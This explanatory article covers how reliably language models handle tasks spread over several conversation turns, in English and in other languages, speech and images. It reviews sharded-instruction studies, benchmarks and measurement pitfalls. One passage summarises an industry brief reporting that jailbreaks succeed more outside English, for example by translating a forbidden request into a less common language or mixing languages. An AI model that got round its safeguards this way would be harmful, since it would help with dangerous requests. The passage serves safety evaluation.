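# Conversational reliability of language models beyond English text: other languages, speech, images and video

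## What is conversational reliability, and what was found in English text?

Conversational reliability is how consistently a large language model reaches the right result when the user spreads a task over several messages, called turns. Researchers usually measure it by giving a model the same task twice, once in a single message and once in pieces over several turns, and comparing the scores. The conversational loss is the single-turn score minus the multi-turn score.

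A school arithmetic problem shows how such a loss can happen. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes. How long will it take him to have 60? Eight snowballs melt per hour, so his stock grows by 12 an hour and the answer is five hours. Now suppose the user sends the same problem in four messages. The first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for his snowball fight, the second gives his rate of 20 an hour, and the third gives his target of 60. The model may well answer "three hours" at this point, which assumes that nothing melts. The fourth message then mentions the melting. If the model solves the whole problem again, it gets five hours. But if it adjusts its earlier answer, it may reason that 24 snowballs melt in three hours and that replacing them takes another 1.2 hours, for a total of 4.2 hours. This is wrong because snowballs keep melting during the extra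 time.

The patched answer is invented, but the problem comes from *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (Laban, Hayashi and colleagues, 2025), which splits it into five messages, one of which only gives background. The study's logs contain real failures of a similar kind. In one, the user wanted a calorie total for some pastries and gave the details over six messages. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, first made up four pastries of its own and ended by reporting the calories of the blueberry muffins alone. ICLR 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, named the study one of its Outstanding Papers.

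### How the test works

Laban and colleagues split complete instructions from existing English benchmarks (standard collections of test problems) into pieces they call shards. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, first marked the separate units of information in each instruction, and the team dropped any instruction with fewer than three. The model then rewrote the units as short conversational messages. The first message had to state the general goal, and the others had to make sense in any order. To check that no information had been lost, the team combined all the shards into one message, in the original order and then shuffled, and discarded the instruction if performance on either version was below 80% of performance on the original. Two authors read the remaining instructions and edited them where necessary.

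Each surviving instruction then went to the models in three conditions:

- **FULL:** the model gets the original instruction in one message.
- **CONCAT:** the model gets all the shards in one message, as a bulleted list.
- **SHARDED:** the model gets at most one shard per turn.

CONCAT controls for the rewording. If a model does well on FULL and CONCAT but badly on SHARDED, the rewording cannot be the cause of the drop.

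In the SHARDED condition, a second language model, GPT-4o-mini, simulates the user. It receives the whole instruction and the conversation so far, picks the shard that best fits the tested model's last reply, and rephrases it lightly. If that reply is a question, for instance, the simulated user can answer with the relevant shard. The tested model gets background material such as a database layout, but is not told that the information will arrive in pieces. GPT-4o-mini also checks each reply for an attempted answer and extracts any it finds, which a task-specific scorer then grades. The conversation ends when an answer is correct or the shards run out.

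Laban and colleagues score each conversation by its best attempt. This favours SHARDED, where a model can have several tries, over FULL, where it has one. They also inspected 200 conversations by hand and found that the simulated user's mistakes affected the outcome in only about 2% of them.

The table below lists the six tasks, with two scores for each. Both scores are averages over all the models tested on that task, on a scale from 0 to 100.

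| Task | What the model writes | Source of the problems | FULL | SHARDED |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | A Python function | HumanEval, LiveCodeBench | 72 | 51 |
| Database | A query in the database language SQL | Spider | 88 | 36 |
| Actions | Calls to software tools | Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard | 90 | 51 |
| Math | The answer to a school word problem | GSM8K | 87 | 60 |
| Data-to-text | A caption for a table | ToTTo | 36 | 24 |
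| Summary | A summary of about 20 documents, with citations | Summary of a Haystack | 22 | 14 |

Answers in the first four tasks score 100 if right and 0 if wrong. Captions get a partial score based on how much they overlap with captions that people wrote, and another language model (an LLM judge) scores the summaries.

The team tested fifteen models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o3 from OpenAI, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Anthropic, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro from Google, three Llama models from Meta, and OLMo-2-13B, Phi-4, DeepSeek-R1 and Command-A. They ran each model ten times on each instruction in each condition, for a total of more than 200,000 conversations. Repetition matters because models generate text partly at random, so the same instruction can succeed on one run and fail on the next. The team left OLMo-2-13B and Phi-4 out of the Summary task because its documents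 were too long for them.

### Average, aptitude and unreliability

From the N scores that a model gets on one instruction, S₁ to S_N, Laban and colleagues compute three numbers:

- Average performance: P = (S₁ + S₂ + … + S_N) / N
- Aptitude: A = the 90th percentile of the scores
- Unreliability: U = the 90th percentile minus the 10th percentile

Aptitude is roughly how well the model does when things go well. Unreliability is the distance between a good run and a bad one.

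In an invented example, a model runs one instruction ten times in the FULL condition and scores 80, 80, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 90, 100 and 100. The average is P = 90, the 90th percentile is A = 100, and the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles is U = 100 − 80 = 20. In the SHARDED condition it scores 20, 20, 40, 50, 60, 70, 80, 80, 90 and 90, so P = 60, A = 90 and U = 90 − 20 = 70. The average falls by 30 points mainly because the bad runs are far worse, while the good runs are nearly as good as before. A model that scored 60 on all ten runs would have the same average, but with A = 60 and U = 0, so trying again would not help.

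On a right-or-wrong task, a model that succeeds on six out of ten runs of a single instruction has A = 100 and U = 100. The published figures are averages over about a hundred instructions per task, so an unreliability of 50 on such a task means that the model succeeds on some runs and fails on others for roughly half the instructions.

### What the study found, and its two headline figures

Scores fell for all fifteen models. They fell on every task except Data-to-text for Command-A, which scored 27.7 in FULL and 27.9 in SHARDED, although Laban and colleagues write that every model got worse on every task. CONCAT scores averaged 95.1% of FULL scores. The 80% filter weakens this check because it makes a high CONCAT score likely in advance, but the result still rules out lost information as the main cause of so large a drop.

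The abstract gives an average drop of 39%, while the introduction describes a fall from 90% to 65%. The figures differ in kind, because the 39% is a relative drop. Each model's SHARDED score on each task is expressed as a percentage of its FULL score, and these percentages are then averaged. GPT-4o, for instance, kept 72% of its score on Math and 44% on Summary, and 58% on average over the six tasks. The mean over the fifteen models is 61%, which gives the drop of 39%. Low-scoring tasks count as much as high-scoring ones in this average. For example, GPT-4o lost 26 points on Math and only 13 on Summary, but its percentage loss was larger on Summary.

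The fall from 90 to 65 is 25 points, a relative loss of 28%, so arithmetic alone does not reconcile the two figures. The introduction does not state which models or tasks the 90 and the 65 refer to, and they are not the overall means. Averaging the paper's table over all models and tasks gives 66.5 for FULL and 39.6 for SHARDED, a loss of 27 points. The introduction's drop is therefore about the right size, but its starting level fits only the stronger models on the easier tasks.

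Most of the loss came from unreliability, which rose by 112% from FULL to SHARDED, while aptitude fell by 16%. In SHARDED, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points. More capable models were also more reliable in the single-turn conditions, but all fifteen were about equally unreliable in SHARDED. The two models that reason at length before answering, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the rest.

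The effect appears even in short conversations. A smaller experiment used 31 instructions, each divided into anything from one to eight messages. GPT-4o's unreliability rose from 19 points with one message to 49 with two, and further division made comparatively little difference. The instructions were unusually complex, which may exaggerate the initial increase.

The logs suggest that answering early lowers scores. On Code and Math, conversations in which the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the exchange averaged 30.9, against 64.4 when the first attempt came in the last fifth. This is a correlation, and models may answer later on some kinds of problem for reasons that also affect their scores. But answers also grew longer with each attempt, and even the correct Python programs were 27% longer in SHARDED than in FULL, which is consistent with models keeping material from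 earlier guesses.

Simple remedies helped only partly. Across four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 93.0 in FULL and 59.1 in SHARDED. Adding a final message that repeated everything the user had said raised the SHARDED score to 76.6. Setting the temperature (the parameter that controls randomness) to zero still left an unreliability of about 30 points in multi-turn conversations, because a one-word difference in an early reply can change the rest of the conversation.

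Laban and colleagues found no loss in scores on one task, in which GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini translated German documents into English and received two more sentences each turn. Each new message in this task adds work without changing the work already done. So having many turns is not enough to lower scores; later information also has to affect earlier answers.

The paper also acknowledges that it did not test open-ended work such as creative writing, languages other than English, or anything beyond text. It says losses with real users are likely to be larger, because its simulated user is cooperative and always supplies all the information in the end. That is plausible but not certain, because a real user can also notice a wrong answer and object to it, whereas the simulated user only reveals shards.

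### Newer models on the same tasks

The loss has since shrunk but not disappeared. Laban's team reran the six tasks on models from GPT-5 onward, and the average drop went from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. Python programming improved most, with some models losing only 10 to 20%. *TurnWise* (2026), which uses different conversations, also found that GPT-5 Chat did worse over several turns than in its own single-turn replies.

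In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) ran FULL and SHARDED on five models. Scores fell from FULL to SHARDED by 13.7 points for GPT-5.6 Luna, 16.4 for Grok 4.5, 19.3 for GPT-4o, 21.1 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok 4.5 had the highest single-turn score but not the smallest loss, so a model's score on complete instructions is a poor guide to how much it loses when they are divided.

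These numbers are not directly comparable with the earlier ones. GPT-4o lost 19 points in Li and colleagues' study but 28 in Laban and colleagues'. Li and colleagues grade only the last reply and set the temperature to zero, and either choice can change the result. It is safer to compare models within their study, where GPT-5.6 Luna lost about 30% fewer points than GPT-4o. They also found that blanking out a model's earlier replies raises its final score on some tasks and lowers it on others. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to reduce the loss through training.

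### MultiChallenge

Several of the later tests in speech and in other languages descend from a different English benchmark. Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues (2025), in *MultiChallenge*, collected 273 conversations of up to ten turns, each ending with a user message that the tested model must answer. They fall into four categories:

- **Instruction retention.** The user sets a rule at the start that must hold throughout. Someone planning a children's film festival, for example, rules out films with a UK age rating of 15 or 18, and later asks for historical films.
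- **Inference memory.** A detail from earlier matters to the last request, but the user does not repeat it. A user mentions in passing that his girlfriend has a nut allergy, and some turns later asks for dessert recipes to make for her.
- **Reliable versioned editing.** The user revises a document or a schedule several times and then refers back to an earlier version, which the model has to identify and edit correctly.
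- **Self-coherence.** The user contradicts something the model said before, and the model should not simply agree. In one conversation the model has explained that an e-reader needs registering once it is on the wifi network; the user later suggests that the only step left is to choose a book.

MultiChallenge grades each conversation with one human-written rubric item, a yes-or-no criterion that the final reply must meet. In the nut allergy example, the question is whether any of the suggested recipes contains nuts. An LLM judge sees the final reply and this question, and does not need the conversation. Its verdicts matched those of experienced human raters 94% of the time. When the judge instead got the whole conversation and general criteria for the category, agreement was 37%, lower than random guessing would give. A judge that passed nearly every reply would have about the same agreement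 rate, because most replies to this test fail.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best of the six models tested at launch, passing 41.4% of conversations, while GPT-4o passed 12.5%. The scores are low partly by design, because Sirdeshmukh and colleagues kept a conversation only if at least three of the six models failed it. MultiChallenge ranks models on multi-turn conversations, but it has no single-message version of each problem, so it doesn't show how much of the difficulty comes from having multiple turns.

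Gupta and Siegel (2026), in *MultiChallenge Update*, replaced the judge, revised 54 of the conversations to remove ambiguities, and tested newer models. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest with 65.7%, followed by GPT-5.1 Thinking with 63.4%. Versioned editing was the hardest category, where the models averaged about 38.5%. Because the judge and some of the questions changed, the rise from 41% to 66% can't be attributed entirely to better models.

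Many benchmarks attach several rubric items to one conversation and count it as passed only if the reply meets all of them. If a reply has a 90% chance of meeting each of six independent items, it passes only 53% of the time. Six is the median number of items per task in the rubric part of the benchmark in *COMPLEXIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Xu, Chen and colleagues also graded identical replies with three different judges and found that changing the judge moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of the models. A difference of a few points between two studies with different judges therefore means little.

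### Fixed history, self-generated history and self-play

The studies above also differ in who writes the earlier part of the conversation, and this limits what each can detect.

MultiChallenge and ComplexIF give every model the same prewritten conversation history and score only its last reply. This makes the comparison between models fair and easy to repeat, and when a model fails, researchers know exactly what text it was given. But a fixed history can't reveal whether a model would be misled by its own mistakes, because another model or a person wrote the earlier replies. This may be why conversation length mattered so little in both benchmarks. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues saw no trend with the number of turns, and Xu and colleagues found no detectable effect between four and ten turns. Another possible reason is that the user in these tests adds requests and rules but doesn't withhold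 facts needed to answer the first question.

SHARDED uses a self-generated history, in which the model's own replies stay in the conversation, errors included. Only this setup can capture snowballing failures, where a guess in one turn damages the answer in a later one. But it also means that no two models have the same conversation. A model that asks a good question early gets a different next message from one that guesses, so a gap between two models' scores reflects both their skill at answering and the course each conversation took. Averaging out chance differences takes many runs, and the simulated user is another source of error.

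In self-play, language models improvise both sides of the conversation. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues used a similar method to draft their test conversations. One model planned a strategy, a second acted as a user trying to provoke a particular kind of failure, and a third, drawn at random from six, replied as the assistant. People still had to edit or discard the drafts, which took an average of 74 minutes per finished conversation, compared with 154 minutes for one written from scratch. Self-play is good at finding failures that nobody thought to script but poor at measuring them, because there is no agreed right answer or single-turn version to compare with, and either side can cause a failure.

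## What comparison would show that an English text result does not transfer?

Nearly all the scores so far come from English text. If a model scores lower in some other setting X, such as Thai text or spoken English, it is tempting to conclude that the model copes worse with conversation there. But a low score can mean several things, and people often run three claims together:

- There is a level gap: the multi-turn score is lower in X than in English text.
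- There is a conversational loss in X, not only in English text.
- There is an extra loss: the drop from single-turn to multi-turn is larger in X than in English text.

Write S for a single-turn score, M for a multi-turn score and E for English text. The level gap is M_E − M_X and the conversational loss is S_X − M_X. The extra loss needs all four scores:

extra loss = (S_X − M_X) − (S_E − M_E)

Only the extra loss bears on whether the English result transfers. If it is zero, the loss in English text is a good guide to the loss in X, however low the scores in X are. Here are two invented versions of X:

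| Setting | Single-turn | Multi-turn | Conversational loss | Extra loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 90 | 65 | 25 | |
| X, with no extra loss | 80 | 55 | 25 | 0 |
| X, with an extra loss | 80 | 45 | 35 | 10 |

Both versions of X have a level gap and a conversational loss. When X goes from 80 to 55, the model scores 10 points lower than in English with or without a conversation, so the problem lies with the language or the audio. When X goes from 80 to 45, the level gap is 20 points, made up of the 10-point gap in the single-turn scores and 10 points of extra loss in conversation. Because the level gap is the sum of the single-turn gap and the extra loss, a study that reports only multi-turn scores can't show how much comes from each.

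Nguyen, Adila and colleagues (2026) measured a carefully controlled level gap in *SEATauBench*. They moved English customer-service tasks, in which a model talks to a simulated customer and operates booking or ordering tools, into five Asian languages one layer at a time. Average success fell from 62% in English to 51% when the conversation, tool descriptions and company policies were all in the other language. The benchmark has no version in which the customer states the whole request at once, so nobody can tell how much of the 11-point drop is due to conversation.

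### Points, percentages and odds

Whether X shows an extra loss can depend on whether the loss is measured in points or as a share of the starting score. If English falls from 90 to 65 and X falls from 80 to 55, both lose 25 points, but English loses 28% of its starting score and X loses 31%. The two measures can also give opposite results. If X instead falls from 60 to 40, it loses fewer points than English (20 against 25) but a larger share of its starting score (33% against 28%).

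Statisticians often compare right-or-wrong outcomes by their odds, the number of successes per failure, and this gives yet another answer. In English the odds fall from 9 to about 1.9, a factor of 4.8. If X falls from 80 to 55, its odds fall by a factor of only 3.3, so by this measure X loses less than English. If X falls from 80 to 45, the factor is 4.9, almost the same as in English, even though X loses 10 more points.

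Points are the easiest scale to interpret for someone who uses the model. An extra loss of 10 points means that spreading each task over several turns causes ten more failures per 100 tasks in X than in English. Percentages are better for showing how much of its single-turn ability a model keeps. Li and colleagues report losses in points but warn that these may depend partly on the starting score. If a study publishes all four scores, readers can calculate whichever measure they prefer. An extra loss that appears on only one scale deserves some suspicion.

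Very low starting scores are a bigger problem. A model that solves 12% of tasks in a single message can't lose more than 12 points, and a fall from 12% to 4% looks small beside the 25-point fall in English, even though two-thirds of the successes have gone. *Afri-MCQA* (2026) tests models on questions about images in 15 African languages. The open-weight models it covers had near-zero accuracy on open-ended questions in those languages, so a conversational version of the test could hardly reveal a loss for them.

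One way to avoid this floor is to compare only tasks that the model solves in a single message in both languages. The single-message score must then come from new runs, separate from those used to select the tasks. Suppose that a model has a 50% chance of solving some task regardless of the number of turns. It will pass the selection run half the time, and if it then fails the multi-turn test, the conversation will appear to have caused the failure. If X has more of these tasks than English does, the comparison will show an extra loss in X that isn't real.

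### When every item must pass

Scoring that requires a reply to meet every rubric item also magnifies small differences. With four independent items, a reply passes 81% of the time if it has a 95% chance of meeting each one (0.95⁴), but 66% of the time if that chance is 90%. A 5-point difference per item therefore becomes a difference of almost 16 points in the pass rate.

The same scoring can create or hide an extra loss. Suppose that in English the chance of getting each item right falls from 95% in a single message to 90% over several turns, and that in X it falls from 90% to 85%. Both lose five points per item, so X has no extra loss. But with four items to a conversation, English falls from 81.5% to 65.6% and X from 65.6% to 52.2%, so English appears to lose about two points more than X.

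The effect grows with the number of items. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026), a test of long conversations in Chinese, has 6,317 criteria for 209 tasks, or about 30 per task. If the 30 criteria were independent, a model that met each one 99% of the time would meet all of them on 74% of tasks, and a model that met each one 95% of the time would do so on 21%. *Hy-MultiTurn* reports both a strict score and a weighted score that allows partial credit.

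In practice items aren't independent, because a model that has misunderstood a conversation tends to fail several at once. This reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. *ToolTurns* (Gholami, King and Flanigan, 2026) tested agents on dialogues with three requests each. The best agent resolved 69.6% of individual requests but only 39.8% of complete dialogues. If successes had been independent, it would have resolved at most 34% of complete dialogues.

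Weaker models lose the most when constraints are added. In *IFMTBench* (2026), which tests whether models follow instructions about how to translate, replacing a single constraint with several lowered the score by 8.1% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and by 81.8% for the very small Qwen3.5 0.8B. The paper attributes this to its multiplicative scoring, which turns small slips on individual constraints into total failures. A model may well behave like a weaker model in its weaker language. If so, strict scoring would inflate its losses in that language, even if conversation did no special harm.

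### Matching the tasks

S and M have to come from the same tasks. *VoiceAgentBench* (2025), a test of spoken requests to operate software tools, has one category for single requests and another in which the right tool call depends on an earlier dialogue. The two categories use different tasks, so the difference between their scores would not measure conversational loss.

A single-turn control should also restate the user's question so that it makes sense without the earlier conversation. *M3-DuplexBench* (Fukuda, Ando and colleagues, 2026) tested full-duplex speech models, which can listen and speak at the same time, in English and Japanese. In its "Single" condition the model hears only the user's latest utterance, and in its "Multi" conditions it also hears what came before. This is a sensible way to study the timing of replies, but many questions in a conversation make no sense alone.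 If the user has been asking about a singer and then says "When did she leave the band?", a model that hears only this question has no way to identify the singer, so the control should include her name in the question.

The tasks should also match across languages. Fukuda and colleagues translated their English questions into Japanese, but chose the recordings with the best sound quality separately for each language. The final test sets have 49 English and 45 Japanese dialogues, and only 23 dialogues appear in both. Any difference in results between the two languages therefore partly reflects different questions.

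The grading also has to stay the same. In a pilot on Indonesian–Korean translation, *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (2026) scored the same opening message with two checklists. The checklist written for whole conversations gave scores 22 to 24 points higher than the original single-turn checklist, and reusing the single-turn checklist removed nearly all of the difference. The pilot had only five conversations per system, but a gap that large could hide a conversational loss as big as the one in English.

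Splitting a task into shards can also change it. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026), which is about document retrieval despite its title, applied the sharding method to questions that take several steps to answer. The model that wrote the shards sometimes leaked an intermediate answer or turned a clue into a direct question, so the researchers tightened the rules. Translation adds new ways to leak information. For example, "my friend" doesn't specify gender in English, but a Spanish translator has to choose between *amigo* and *amiga*.

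Finally, both languages need to be tested with the same protocol. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of multi-turn research on text models, treats fixed-history tests and interactive ones, such as SHARDED, as different problems. If a researcher compared the loss on an interactive English test with the loss on a fixed-history Thai test, the difference could come from the protocol alone. Even using the same protocol may not be enough, because Nguyen and colleagues point out that when they change the language of the conversation, the simulated customer's behaviour may change as well as the agent's.

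### How many tasks does it take?

Using the same items in both conditions makes a comparison fairer and requires fewer items. *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* (2026) gave models the same conversations as transcripts and as audio in ten languages. Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Omni has 14,036 pairs of results, each pair on the same rubric item. The model passed 11,270 items in both forms, 762 only from the transcript, 674 only from speech, and 1,330 in neither. Its pass rates were almost equal, at 85.7% from transcripts and 85.1% from speech, but the outcome differed on about a tenth of the items. Because most outcomes matched, much of the random variation cancels, and a paired comparison needs only about two-fifths as many items as one that treats the two sets of results as unrelated.

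An extra loss still takes far more data than a single conversational loss. Give each task a value of +1 if the model passes it only in the single-turn version, −1 if it passes only in the multi-turn version, and 0 otherwise. The average of these values is the conversational loss. If b is the share of tasks at +1 and c the share at −1, their variance is

V = b + c − (b − c)²

To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d at the usual 5% significance level, a study needs roughly

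n = 7.85 × V / d²

tasks. In the invented English example, suppose that b is 30% and c is 5%, which gives the loss of 25 points. Then V is 0.2875, and 36 tasks are enough to detect the loss.

The version of X that falls from 80 to 45 has b at 40% and c at 5%, so V is 0.3275, and the extra loss is 10 points. If the tasks in the two languages are unrelated, the variances add up to 0.615, and the study needs about 480 tasks in each language. If the study uses the same tasks in both languages, and a task's values in the two languages have a correlation of 0.5, it needs about 240.

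Much of the jump from 36 to 480 comes from looking for 10 points instead of 25. But an extra loss is also harder to detect than an ordinary loss of the same size. With unrelated tasks, the variance roughly doubles, so each language needs twice as many tasks. Testing two languages doubles the number of model runs again, to about four times as many in total.

Existing tests are small by this standard. Laban and colleagues used about a hundred instructions per task. With the invented figures above, a test with a hundred tasks per language would reliably detect only an extra loss of at least 16 points, or 22 with unrelated tasks. The ten-language speech test has 354 conversations, which lowers these thresholds to about 8 and 12 points. Repeated runs help, but they can't make up for too few tasks.

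The speech test shows how hard it is to estimate such differences precisely. The researchers replaced the earlier spoken turns, the latest one, or both with transcripts, and checked whether the effect of replacing both differed from the sum of the separate effects. This is also a difference between differences. Its 95% interval included zero for five of the six models, although some of the separate effects were large.

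### What the existing tests cover

Tests of written conversation outside English include SEATauBench, *Hy-MultiTurn* and *J-tau* (2026), which covers customer service in Japanese. In *Language Equality has a Price* (Hakimov, Osswald and colleagues, 2026), models play word, map and negotiation games in 30 languages. Among spoken tests, *Audio MultiChallenge* (2025) adapts the MultiChallenge approach to recorded English speech, and *InteractiveOmni* (2025) includes 244 synthetic spoken dialogues. *MultiVerse* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests conversations about images. *When History Helps and Hurts* (Sun, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents ReTurn, a test in which the user shows the model a series of video or audio clips.

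The table lists these tests by scope. "No" in the last column means the published design has no condition that gives the model the same task in a single message. A dash marks a test that does not target a particular language; most of these are probably in English.

| Test | Languages | Input | Output | Turns | Protocol | Matched single-turn control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laban and colleagues, SHARDED | English | Text | Text | Up to one per shard | Simulated user, self-generated history | Yes |
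| Sirdeshmukh and colleagues, MultiChallenge | English | Text | Text | Up to 10 | Fixed history | No |
| *Hy-MultiTurn* | Chinese | Text | Text | 12–76 | Prewritten tasks | No |
| Nguyen and colleagues, SEATauBench | English, Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian, Filipino | Text | Text, tool calls | Varies | Simulated user, self-generated history | No |
| *J-tau* | Japanese | Text | Text, tool calls | Varies | Simulated user, self-generated history | No |
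| Hakimov and colleagues | 30, including all 24 official EU languages | Text | Text | Varies by game | Self-play | No |
| *Audio MultiChallenge* | English | Speech | Reply, graded as text | Varies | Fixed history | No |
| *Do Multi-Turn Conversational Capabilities Carry Over from Text to Speech?* | English and nine others | Speech or transcript | Reply, graded as text | About 5 on average | Fixed history | No |
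| Fukuda and colleagues, M3-DuplexBench | English, Japanese | Speech | Speech | About 13 in the source question-and-answer dialogues | Fixed user speech, self-generated or reference history | Partial: drops the history without restating it |
| *InteractiveOmni* | – | Speech | Speech | 2–10 | Fixed history | No |
| Lee and colleagues, MultiVerse | – | Images, text | Text | Varies | Checklist for each turn | No |
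| Sun and colleagues, ReTurn | – | Video, sound, text | Text | 2 or 5 | Scripted user, self-generated history | Yes |

In the table, only SHARDED and ReTurn have a full single-turn control, and neither compares languages. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their comparison of nine multi-turn tests. *TurnWise*, which is not in the table, also matches multi-turn open-ended chats with equivalent single-turn prompts.

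ReTurn comes closest to measuring an extra loss. For six models that accept both sound and video, Sun and colleagues subtracted the loss on visual tasks from the loss on audio tasks. All six models lost more on audio when they had to answer a question about an earlier clip while a new clip suggested a different answer, but five of the six lost more on video when they had to apply an earlier question to a new clip. However, the audio and visual tasks are different, and there is no English text version to compare them with.

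### Combinations that remain untested

The most important missing comparison is between languages. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have translated a sharded test into another language and kept the single-turn control, so the extra loss in correct answers is unknown for Chinese and Spanish as well as for smaller languages. Few multilingual tests have several turns. Of the 16 earlier multilingual benchmarks that Hakimov and colleagues compare, only Multi-IF does, and its turns are scripted in advance.

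There also appears to be no test of multi-turn conversation about images or video that is explicitly in a language other than English. VisTW-Dialogue, part of *VisTW* (2025), consists of 131 pairs of an image and a question in Traditional Chinese, so it does not test multi-turn conversation despite its name.

Speech tests cover more languages, but they don't measure what this comparison needs. *IndicFDB* (2026) covers ten languages spoken in India, but it tests how models handle pauses, turn-taking and interruptions, not whether they keep track of a task over several turns. *Afri-MCQA* has spoken questions in African languages but no conversations, and there seems to be no multi-turn speech test for those languages.

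The situation is similar for dialects. *DialectS2S* (2026) has 250 spoken test samples in English, Mandarin, Sichuanese, Cantonese and the Tianjin dialect. It checks whether the model replies in the right variety, how good the reply is and whether listeners could understand it, but not what happens over a conversation. The best data for a proper comparison may come from *Dial HEALTHDIAL for Advice* (2026), which has 6,000 parallel health dialogues recorded by native speakers of several varieties of Arabic, Chinese, English and Spanish. The paper uses them to test components such as speech recognition and document retrieval, not whole conversations.

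Sign languages are further behind. *SignGPT* (2026) translates a signed question into English, has a small language model write a reply, and turns the reply into signing. The researchers tested this on 1,000 questions in American Sign Language, with one reply to each. They had no data pairing signed questions with signed answers, so they checked each step separately. A multi-turn test would need whole signed conversations.

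Safety testing has a similar bias towards English. *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), an issue brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, reports that public tests of whether models help with cyberattacks or with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are "especially concentrated in English". Most multilingual safety benchmarks cover 10 to 20 of the world's more than 7,000 languages. The brief also cites a joint exercise led by Singapore's AI Safety Institute that translated over 6,000 prompts into ten languages. Protection against jailbreaks (prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards) was consistently the weakest area, especially outside English.

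The brief describes five ways in which safeguards fail across languages and cultures, such as translating a forbidden request into a less common language or mixing languages within a prompt. None of the five builds up over several turns. To find out whether conversation weakens safeguards more in another language than in English, testers would again need four refusal rates, for the same requests made in one message and over several turns in each language.

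## Do models converse as reliably in other written languages?

Models often converse less reliably in other written languages than in English, but among European languages the gap depends more on the model than on the language. The best commercial models do about as well in many of these languages as in English, while open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) can lose more than half their score in Irish or Maltese. Nearly all of these results show differences in overall score, not in how scores change during a conversation. Only Multi-IF tracks scores from the first turn to the last in several languages. Its scores fall further in other languages than in English, but its design cannot show that conversation is the cause.

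### Multi-IF

*Multi-IF* (He, Jin and colleagues, 2024) extends IFEval to three-turn conversations. IFEval is a set of English prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a word limit or a ban on commas. In *Multi-IF*, a user might ask for an advertisement for a divorce lawyer, then require a particular phrase, then ask for the whole reply in capital letters. Each reply must satisfy every instruction given so far. The user's messages are fixed in advance, but the model's replies stay in the conversation.

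Llama 3.1 405B wrote the extra turns and translated the conversations into seven languages. Human annotators checked the translations and rewrote about 15% of them. The finished test has 4,501 conversations.

Its score is the average of four accuracies. Two measure the share of individual instructions followed, and the other two measure the share of conversations in which the model has followed every instruction so far. Each pair consists of a strict and a loose version. The loose version ignores an opening sentence such as "Certainly, here is the revised version", which would otherwise break a rule about capital letters.

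All fourteen models did worse with each turn. OpenAI's o1-preview, for example, averaged 87.7 on the first turn and 70.7 on the third. Averaging the published scores over the fourteen models gives these figures for each language:

| Language | Turn 1 | Turn 3 | Drop in points | Share of score lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 84.5 | 68.6 | 16 | 19% |
| French | 81.3 | 64.1 | 17 | 21% |
| Chinese | 76.9 | 58.9 | 18 | 23% |
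| Hindi | 74.2 | 56.3 | 18 | 24% |
| Italian | 81.9 | 63.3 | 19 | 23% |
| Portuguese | 82.0 | 62.8 | 19 | 23% |
| Spanish | 83.1 | 63.1 | 20 | 24% |
| Russian | 76.5 | 49.2 | 27 | 36% |

English has the smallest drop, whether in points or as a share of the starting score, but most other languages drop only one to four points more. When the drop is measured in odds instead, French, Chinese and Hindi lose slightly less than English, while Italian, Portuguese, Spanish and Russian still lose more.

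Individual models can show larger differences between languages. English was o1-preview's second-worst language on the first turn but its best on the third. Between those turns, its score fell 8 points in English and 18 in Spanish, so a one-turn test would have ranked Spanish above English, the reverse of their order on the third turn.

The third turn carries more instructions than the first, so these drops combine the effect of conversation with the effect of having more rules to follow. He and colleagues did not separate the two by giving models the same full set of instructions in a single message. The prompts also differ between languages. The English set is larger, and some instructions can't be translated because, for instance, Chinese has no capital letters. It is therefore plausible but unproven that models lose more reliability over a conversation in other languages than in English.

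Russian stands out in Multi-IF, where all fourteen models dropped further in it than in English. He and colleagues suggest that the models had too little Russian training data. That is hard to reconcile with later work by Hakimov and colleagues, who found more crawled web text in Russian than in any other language they tested except English. In their dialogue games, Russian ties for fifth out of 30 languages. Russian errors in Multi-IF were especially common on instructions about how a reply should start or end, so the cause may lie in those instructions or in the program that checks them.

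He and colleagues also measured forgetting, the share of instructions that a model obeyed on one turn and broke on the next. It was usually higher from the first turn to the second than from the second to the third. Models also corrected some earlier failures, and o1-preview and o1-mini corrected about a quarter of theirs. Some of the forgetting and correction must be chance, since a model that obeys a rule nine times out of ten will sometimes break it after obeying it. The main results report forgetting by model and not by language, so they don't show whether models forget more outside English.

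Later results add little about the drop across turns. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B-A22B-Thinking-2507 ranks first of 20 models on LLM Stats' *Multi-IF* leaderboard, with a score of 80.6. o1-preview averaged 78.9 over its three turns, so the newer score would be a small improvement if the leaderboard uses the same average. But a single overall score doesn't show whether the newer model loses less per turn or just starts higher.

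Zeng, Lyu and colleagues (2025) adapted IFEval to 30 languages and found a performance gap of 25 to 35% between languages with plenty of training data and languages with little. The prompts are single-turn, so a large gap can exist even before a conversation continues past the first reply.

### Dialogue games in 30 languages

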